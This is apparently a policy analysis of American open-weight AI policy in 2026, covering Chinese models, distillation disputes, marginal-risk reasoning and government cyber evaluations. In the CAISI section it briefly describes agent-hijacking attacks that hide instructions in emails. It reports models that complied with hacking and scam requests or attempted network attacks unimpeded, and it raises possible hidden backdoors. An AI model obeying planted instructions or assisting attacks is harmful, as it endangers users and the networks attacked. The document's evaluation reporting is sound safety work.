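Some actions did favour open weights. The Energy Department commissioned Genesis-Science-1, though it justified the model mainly by scientists' needs. In early August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the review would exempt open-weight models from American companies. Exemption from a voluntary review makes little practical difference to developers, but it shows that officials did not want to discourage American releases.

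Later that month the White House updated its list of technologies critical to national security, which does not include open-weight AI. The list is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the 24-page strategy mentions neither open weights nor open-source software, although the list includes digital assets and brain-computer interfaces.

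The omission of open weights from the list means little. The list includes "foundation models", which can be open or closed, and it names technologies rather than ways of releasing them. The White House also wrote that the entries under each heading "are not meant to be comprehensive". Biden's 2024 list had no entry for open weights either, so Trump's officials did not remove one.

The rest of the strategy doesn't mention open models, which is better evidence. It quotes the administration's wish for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", and calls for shaping those standards with allies and international bodies. The Action Plan had recommended open models for much the same purpose. Both documents came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The later one deals mainly with military competition, which may explain part of the difference. But a strategy for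 technological competition would have been an obvious place to mention open models if officials had considered them an important source of national power.

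## When rivalry with China counts against open models

By 2026 many American companies were building on Chinese open models. If the geostrategic argument is right, this was increasing China's influence in the United States. Officials who accepted that argument had reason both to promote American open models and to restrict Chinese ones.

The practical arguments for open weights apply to models from any country. A free Chinese model that a company runs itself is as cheap, private and open to inspection as an equally good American one. The rivalry argument supports only openness by American developers, so it conflicts with the practical arguments when the best free model is Chinese.

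### Dependence on free models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China set out the case against Chinese models in a joint report published on 20 November. The two chairmen compared the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The new report describes open-weight releases as a Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and warns that China has begun to make money from it.

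The comparison has the same weakness as the one with telecoms in Ethiopia, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had relied on this feature of open weights when he promoted them abroad as a source of sovereignty. His argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese weights make Americans dependent on China.

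Security is a better reason to treat the two differently. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A hidden flaw could harm a company even if it never needed anything more from the developer. But the warning is a claim about what the weights contain, so it needs technical evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the rivalry seriously but drew neither conclusion. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether those governments publish the weights or whether American businesses use them. His view that a ban would miss the main threat deserves some weight, because a ban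 would have protected his company from competition.

### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The model is divided into 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, which saves computing power. Moonshot said the model outperformed every rival except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

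On 20 July, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. Most of the specific measures dated from the previous year, according to a detailed summary in iFeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026):

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director discussed publishing security warnings about Chinese developers.
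- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for any incident.
- In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule within the government that would have used its supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models.

None of these took effect, because officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped them. But the draft rule shows that the Commerce Department was working on restrictions on Chinese open models the same summer the White House published the Action Plan. The administration was already divided over open models before Kimi K3 appeared, and its position shifted because the balance between its factions changed. Guancha notes that opponents of restrictions had lost allies such as Sriram Krishnan, who had left his post as a senior White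 House adviser on AI policy.

The measures under discussion in July stopped short of a ban. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. Purchasing limits apply to agencies and their suppliers. A warning has no legal force, but a bank's lawyers may treat it as a prohibition. The Entity List mainly controls what American companies may supply to a foreign company, so it is unclear how a listing would affect someone who downloads a free model. The threat of a listing could still drive customers away.

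Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a full ban would have been hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Within the United States, the companies that host models are an obvious candidate. Few startups own the machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so an order that made hosts liable could remove it from most of the market even if downloading it stayed legal.

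Officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies by 18 November, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury Department and OSTP had discussed a milder measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Its supporters hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

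Disclosure would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb told Reuters that it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which kept its data separate and protected. If that is right, disclosure would embarrass the company for a practice that carries little risk to customers' data. Disclosure might be more useful for informing officials, since the House committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

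OSTP's interest in discouraging the use of Chinese open models is consistent with the Action Plan, which it also produced, if "leading open models" in the plan always meant American ones. The White House reportedly made a similar distinction by nationality when it exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review.

### Who would lose access

Critics and supporters of restrictions agree that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee found none at the price and performance that customers want, and the capable open-weight models that Hedlin named in September were all Chinese: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An effective restriction would therefore leave startups with weaker open models or more expensive closed ones. It would also hurt researchers, because many of their published experiments use Qwen.

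David Sacks wrote on X on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories, already a duopoly by model revenue, were trying to use the government to eliminate open competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials a new proposal to restrict open models. Amodei's denial that he ever sought a ban does not necessarily contradict this, because the source was also describing measures short of a ban and did not name the laboratories.

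Supporters of restrictions reply with an argument that also favours open weights. An August 2026 essay in Just Security argued that Chinese models are displacing America's own open-source developers as they spread among American firms. On this view, free Chinese models take customers that companies such as Arcee and Reflection need, and a restriction would give American companies room to grow.

Restricting the hosting of Chinese open models might in time move customers to American open models, but a restriction could take effect at once, while a large open model takes a great deal of money and computing power to train. In the meantime, customers would probably go to closed American models, and some would stay with them. The House committee put building an American alternative first among its recommendations. If the government did that before restricting anything, the price and quality of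 the American models might make restrictions less necessary.

### The dispute over distillation

Officials also accused Chinese developers of copying models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at far less cost than developing it independently. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so it works on closed models too.

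In April 2026 Kratsios accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department led a campaign to raise the issue with other governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen through distillation. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping supply the data that trains Chinese models, which complicates the accusation of theft because a company can sell data willingly.

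The accusation is hard for outsiders to test. A strong case would link particular accounts on an American company's API to a Chinese developer, then show that the developer trained its model on the API's answers. The American company has the account records, and the Chinese developer has the training data. The House report also has a classified annex.

Test results are weaker evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly at cyberattacks. One plausible reason is that a model can't learn to write an exploit from a closed model that refuses to write one. But Moonshot may have trained less on cybersecurity or had less computing power, so the low score does not show where the model's other abilities came from.

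The companies that signed the July letter on open weights replied that distillation is a normal technique. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* quotes their definition, "using one model's outputs to help train or improve another", and their request that policymakers not confuse it with unlawful misappropriation, which they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address. CEPA read this as rejecting the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material, although the letter did not mention Kimi.

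Developers routinely use distillation to make small models, as DeepSeek did when it distilled its own R1 into smaller versions of Qwen and Llama. That does not settle whether a company may train on a rival's outputs when the rival's terms forbid it. The reply is stronger as an argument against banning open weights. A ban would miss a Chinese company that distilled an American model and kept the result closed, and it would hit developers who distilled nothing from an American laboratory. Action against fraudulent accounts or a named company would address the alleged wrong more directly.

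If the accusation is right, and Chinese companies can extract much of a closed model's ability by asking it questions, then withholding American weights protects less than its supporters hoped. Stopping distillation could then also slow progress on the Chinese open models that American startups rely on. Some officials may welcome this, but it would shrink the supply of open models much as a restriction on their use would.

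### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two government assessments from July 2026 provide better evidence about security. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with general ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

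The gap with American models varied greatly by subject. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on three sets of mathematics problems, about the same as the best American models. It scored 42% on PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61% and its Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot have trained on its problems. The result casts doubt on Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

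CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models without the external safeguards that ordinary users face, to measure the most those models could do.

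CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's security and safeguards produced mixed results. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on the model, and none succeeded. It also held out against newly generated attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how fully the model answered these questions but did not measure whether the answers were correct.

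UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published preliminary results on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few cyber tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Those models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

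The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

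Supporters of restrictions have drawn broader conclusions from CAISI's work than it supports. The Just Security essay cites CAISI's reports as showing that safeguards on Chinese models are "consistently weak" and that the models are deeply aligned with the Communist Party. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. But GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not test for political bias. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had included censorship, so the change suggests that the government's technical concern had moved from the political content of Chinese models' output to what the models can help someone do.

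Neither assessment looked for a deliberately planted backdoor, the kind of flaw that would best support treating Chinese weights differently. The safeguard results support concern about open weights in general more than about China. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the comparison does not separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. CAISI also noted that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, however strong they are. An American model as capable as Kimi K3 would present the same problem once its developer released the weights, so officials would need some further reason to restrict only the Chinese model.

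### If China stops publishing

The American argument assumes that Chinese companies will keep giving models away. That became less certain in July 2026. The Wire China (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options went as far as barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed its export controls on AI.

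CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* treated the proposal as a potential shift, but the proposal's terms are fairly favourable to open releases. The notice itself, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) from China's Ministry of Commerce, excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the controls would not reach models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.2. For new releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences and other conveniences, according to a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

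Under the draft, a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers. It could get an automatic licence only in lower-risk cases, such as using its own cloud abroad, but publishing the same weights for everyone would qualify for one. The draft therefore restricts open release less than some private sales, which would be surprising if the government were trying to end open release.

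China's draft export controls cover 40 technologies, including some in biomedicine and solar power, and would ban the export of 14. The prohibited list is more threatening than the restricted one. It includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would also prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data.

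These categories describe specialised tools more clearly than general models. Kimi K3 is a general model that can attack a small network. If officials decided that this ability made it a system for generating malicious code, they could block its successors under the draft. The best general models are the most likely to have this ability. If officials applied the ban only to purpose-built hacking tools, most open releases could continue.

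A temporary registration rule, effective immediately, requires companies to tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The rule suits a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient or price. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nonetheless available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministry accepted comments on the draft until 15 November.

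Beijing has reasons to let open-model releases continue. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American computing hardware, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that fear of dissidents probably won't end the releases, because the authorities already control what people can say online. Fear of cyberattacks is more likely to end them, and that fear would grow as the models improved.

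If Chinese companies did stop publishing their models, the American rivalry argument would lose its most urgent premise, that the United States needs open models of its own to keep foreign users away from new Chinese ones. The US position would be closer to the one NTIA assumed in 2024, when American open models were ahead, and officials could again argue that publishing them gives China something it lacks. That argument would be weaker than in 2024, because Chinese companies would still have strong private models and everyone would keep the weights already published.

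If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing new open models, the hope of gaining influence by supplying their foreign users would remain, but American developers might have less reason to do so. Competition from DeepSeek helped push OpenAI to publish weights again, and without a free Chinese rival, OpenAI could keep more of its models closed. American startups and researchers would lose new Chinese models, much as they would under a ban from Washington. They would have a greater need for cheap, private models that they can inspect, and that part of the case for American open weights never depended on China.

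## Marginal risk and the reserved power to restrict

A government has to decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits of open weights to startups, researchers and American influence. Biden's officials tried to estimate the extra danger from publishing weights. In July 2024 they found too little evidence to justify restrictions and asked the government to keep checking whether that had changed. The Action Plan's paragraphs on open models include neither an estimate of this danger nor a plan to keep checking. In 2026 the White House took up testing before release, but reportedly left out American open models.

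### What marginal risk measures

NTIA defined marginal risk as the risk that published weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. To count, a risk had to be greater with the weights published than with the model closed, and greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond the risk from models that people could already download, because no one can recall those.

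Suppose criminals break into the networks of 100 small companies a year, using free hacking tools and the open models already in circulation. The table shows what might happen when a developer builds a new model. All the numbers are invented.

| Break-ins a year | Weak new model | New model near the frontier | Second model of equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools and published models only | 100 | 100 | 150 |
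| New model available but closed | 101 | 110 | 150 |
| New model's weights published | 103 | 150 | 152 |
| **Marginal risk of publishing** | **2** | **40** | **2** |

The weak model gives criminals little help whether it is open or closed. The model near the frontier could help them a great deal, but its developer blocks most of the misuse while it is closed. After the developer publishes the weights, there are 50 more break-ins than before. Ten of those would have happened anyway, so the marginal risk is 40 break-ins.

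The answer also depends on how long defenders have had a model of the same ability. If companies had spent a year using a closed model to find and fix their own security flaws, publishing an equally good open one might add 15 break-ins instead of 40. If they had only had a month, it might add nearly 40. An open model close to the frontier is therefore more dangerous because it can do more and because defenders have had less time to prepare for it.

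The last column shows a weakness of the method. Once the first strong model is public, publishing another adds very little risk, so officials who judge releases one at a time could approve a long series of small increases that add up to a large one. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But NTIA still valued the comparison because it stops governments from treating open models more harshly than alternatives with similar risks and benefits.

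NTIA applied the same test to benefits. If small companies prevented 45 break-ins by using the published model to secure their networks, publication would reduce harm overall.

No comparable figures existed in 2024. NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that a model's weights are too dangerous to publish may appear only after publication.

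### NTIA's recommendation

NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond.

Restriction could have meant a ban, export controls, licences or release in stages. It might have kept dangerous abilities from criminals and rival states. But NTIA expected it to hinder safety research and push investment abroad, and to achieve little if other countries published similar models. It also would not have prevented some existing harms, because people were making sexual images of children with models far smaller than those Biden's order covered. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

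The government could have promoted openness through subsidies or its own purchasing, or by leaving developers alone. This approach would have put the least burden on companies, but NTIA objected that it would make the risks harder for officials to understand or address.

NTIA chose monitoring, which it divided into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. It conceded that monitoring would be expensive, could burden small companies, and might expose trade secrets. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

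If the best closed model can do something dangerous, open models will probably be able to do it within months or years, so officials would look to closed models for early evidence. NTIA wanted audits of the strongest closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, and expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. For each danger, officials would choose something to measure, a threshold, and a response. In one of NTIA's examples, a chatbot guides an amateur through making a weapon, and officials would track how much expertise and which materials the amateur still needed.

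Evaluation meant comparing these measurements with the thresholds and estimating the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If open models usually take six months to match closed ones, officials have about six months to act once they see a dangerous ability in a closed model.

Under the approach proposed by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the government would consider restricting a model if its marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits. It could forbid the model's distribution, allow access only through a hosted service, or order platforms to remove the weights. NTIA thought such steps "should require significant evidence of risk", and that other measures would often be more effective, such as controlling the materials for a weapon or improving filters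 for fraudulent email.

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were appropriate in July 2024, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". This reserved the power to restrict later, but that power was still largely a proposal because the government had yet to set the thresholds and hire the people to apply them.

### The January 2025 export rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides controlling chips, it introduced the first American export controls on model weights. They applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, more than developers had used for any open model at the time.

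The bureau left published weights uncontrolled because it judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones and that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. The binding rule applied NTIA's reasoning, and it implied that published weights could be controlled later if open models caught up.

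On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries into tiers. It did not object to how the rule treated open weights, and they stayed as free of controls as before. But the withdrawal removed a government text that had made this freedom depend on the current balance of risk.

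### What happened to the monitoring

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and how they protected their weights. The government lost this source of evidence when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House wrote in the Action Plan, reproduced by AGORA, that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI then did much of the evidence collection that NTIA had in mind. For instance, it tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability and judged the model "still significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. An official would need that comparison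 to estimate the policymaking runway. But there was no published threshold to compare the result with, and no stated plan for what to do if a model crossed one.

The Action Plan's section on open models mentions no risk from publishing weights. In AGORA's copy, the White House writes that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". NTIA had also left the decision to developers, but only "at this time".

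Elsewhere, the plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and tells CAISI to work with developers to evaluate those systems. It adds that risks in American models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. NTIA gave a similar reason for testing closed models, but it wanted a preview of future open models, while the White House wanted one of rival states' models.

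The practice of evaluating models therefore carried over, but the White House's case for open weights no longer included the reserved power to restrict releases. The White House did not renounce that power, and the word "fundamentally" in the plan leaves some room for it, but the plan lists no circumstances in which the government might object to a release.

### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after Claude Mythos alarmed the intelligence community. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

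Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and the two can then choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The order does not mention open weights, but it states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This clause limits only the order itself. It would not prevent Congress from creating a licence or officials from using a power they already had.

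Trump justified the order by writing that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also cites critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the approach as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

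The law firm Ropes & Gray considered the order a real change, describing it in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) as the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, thought it was too weak because companies could still release powerful models as before, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

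The order brought back some of NTIA's proposals, including tests before release and a threshold set by officials. But it covers only cyber abilities and does not provide for restricting a model that crosses the threshold. Ten days later, the government showed that it could act by other means when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such controls would do little about weights already published, though.

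### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. All other information about it comes from unnamed people.

Two news reports described the exemption for open models after officials discussed the framework with technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, cited people familiar with the matter who said that the framework covers a model only if it is American, closed, and state-of-the-art in cybersecurity and hacking. They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. *White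 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), in Politico, cited three people who gave a similar account. The two stories may share sources, so they are not necessarily independent confirmation.

There is weaker evidence that open-weight models could be covered later. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American reporting that models exempt at first might have to undergo review if their abilities improved sharply. None of the accounts includes a threshold for that improvement or details of who would notice it.

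The reports also contain little official reasoning. Ramkumar presented the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Dahlkamp and colleagues described a wish to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China. They also noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. These are the reporters' explanations, and officials may have had others.

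Critics have concentrated on the secrecy. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that concern about AI threats was growing while the framework's text stayed private. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, wrote on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. He described it as a de facto licensing system, and a voluntary review can work much like a licence. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged afterwards. If so, the exemption frees developers of open models from a stronger obligation than the word "voluntary" implies. A column in Cloud Watch, a Japanese trade publication, called the exemption a strange place to draw the line.

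### How far open models trail closed ones

The best estimate for cyber abilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

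The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A low price matters for marginal risk because an attacker can afford to try many more targets.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded, and it could not tell how soon open models would match those gains. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range.

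Measures of general ability mostly give shorter gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results may be a better guide to what a model can do on an unfamiliar problem.

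*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the scores of publicly available closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a week before the NTIA report, was 71 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. On this measure, the lag was about as short when NTIA recommended waiting as it was two years later, but by then a model two months behind the frontier could do more damage.

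A result from October 2026 gives some idea of that damage. When the developers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from that code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing how often a closed model's developer would have stopped the same attacker.

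### Whether the exemption rests on a judgement of risk

The exemption is for American models, and the open ones are further behind the closed frontier than Chinese open models are. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

Officials therefore have a respectable marginal-risk argument. Anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a weaker American model adds little risk. The argument fails if an American developer takes the lead, which is the Action Plan's goal. It also assumes that the Chinese model is better for every harmful purpose and no harder to run.

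American open models are improving quickly too. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on a private test of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, against 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 85.3 for the newer Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models whose cyber abilities prompted international warnings in April. Amazon's test covers ordinary work, so Ergo may be worse at hacking than GPT-5.5. But it would be reasonable for the government to check a model of this kind before an American company publishes it.

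If officials were judging only risk, they would not need a separate exemption for open models, because the NSA's threshold already excludes weak models, open or closed. The exemption changes the outcome only for open models above the threshold, whose publication is likely to add the most risk. Early review is also most useful for these models, because their developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot correct a mistake after release.

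The exemption has a practical defence. The tests are classified, so a small developer cannot easily tell whether its model qualifies, and a clear exemption saves it from asking. Officials may also have judged that no American open model was near the threshold and planned to reconsider when one was. That would be a marginal-risk judgement expressed as a simple rule, and it would fit the report that open models may be covered later. But this plan works only if someone tests open models before publication, and the exemption removes that testing.

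The reported criterion of "state-of-the-art" ability could also miss dangerous open models. If it means ability close to that of the best current model, an open model that always trails by six months will never meet it, even if it becomes far more dangerous than the closed models that worried officials in 2026. Marginal risk depends on what a model lets people do that they could not do before, and its rank among other models is a poor measure of that.

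The exemption, as reported, is consistent with a low estimate of the risk from current American open models, but the White House has published no such estimate. The exemption also replaces the case-by-case judgement that NTIA recommended, and all that remains of the reserved power to restrict is an anonymous remark about what might happen later. Hedlin cited a prediction from AI safety experts that governments would ban open-weight models "before too long", though he thought a ban would be a mistake.

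Congress could put the power into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law by 4 December 2026. For open weights, such a power would be useful only before publication. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply at that stage, requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

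## Openness as a means to safety

Officials who oppose restricting open models can argue that publishing them does little extra harm. Some advocates go further and claim that publishing weights makes AI safer. If they are right, a restriction could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Transparency, defence and resilience

The claim combines three arguments. One is the transparency argument, that outsiders who have the weights can find flaws the developer missed or kept quiet about. This works only if weights reveal more than an API does, outsiders have the skill and computing power to examine them, and someone fixes what they find.

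The defence argument is that people who protect computer networks need AI as good as attackers have. It assumes that closed models do not meet this need, perhaps because they refuse security work or because a hospital cannot send its code to a vendor. It also assumes that defenders will adopt open models faster or more widely than attackers.

The resilience argument is that a society relying on a few closed models is vulnerable if one fails or disappears. The argument assumes that an open model could take over the work and would not fail at the same time for the same reason.

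The signatories of the July 2026 letter that Microsoft organised used all three arguments. They wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Resilience is the most recent of the three to be used as a safety argument. In 2024 NTIA worried about many products depending on one model, but it did not list reducing that dependence among the public-safety benefits of open weights.

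The best example of such a failure came a month before the letter, when a government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. The argument is weaker for theft. The signatories pointed out that intruders can breach closed models, but the harm of theft is that criminals get the weights, and publishing the weights also gives them to criminals.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories also wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Anyone can read the source code, find a mistake and propose a correction. The maintainers then publish a new version for users to install.

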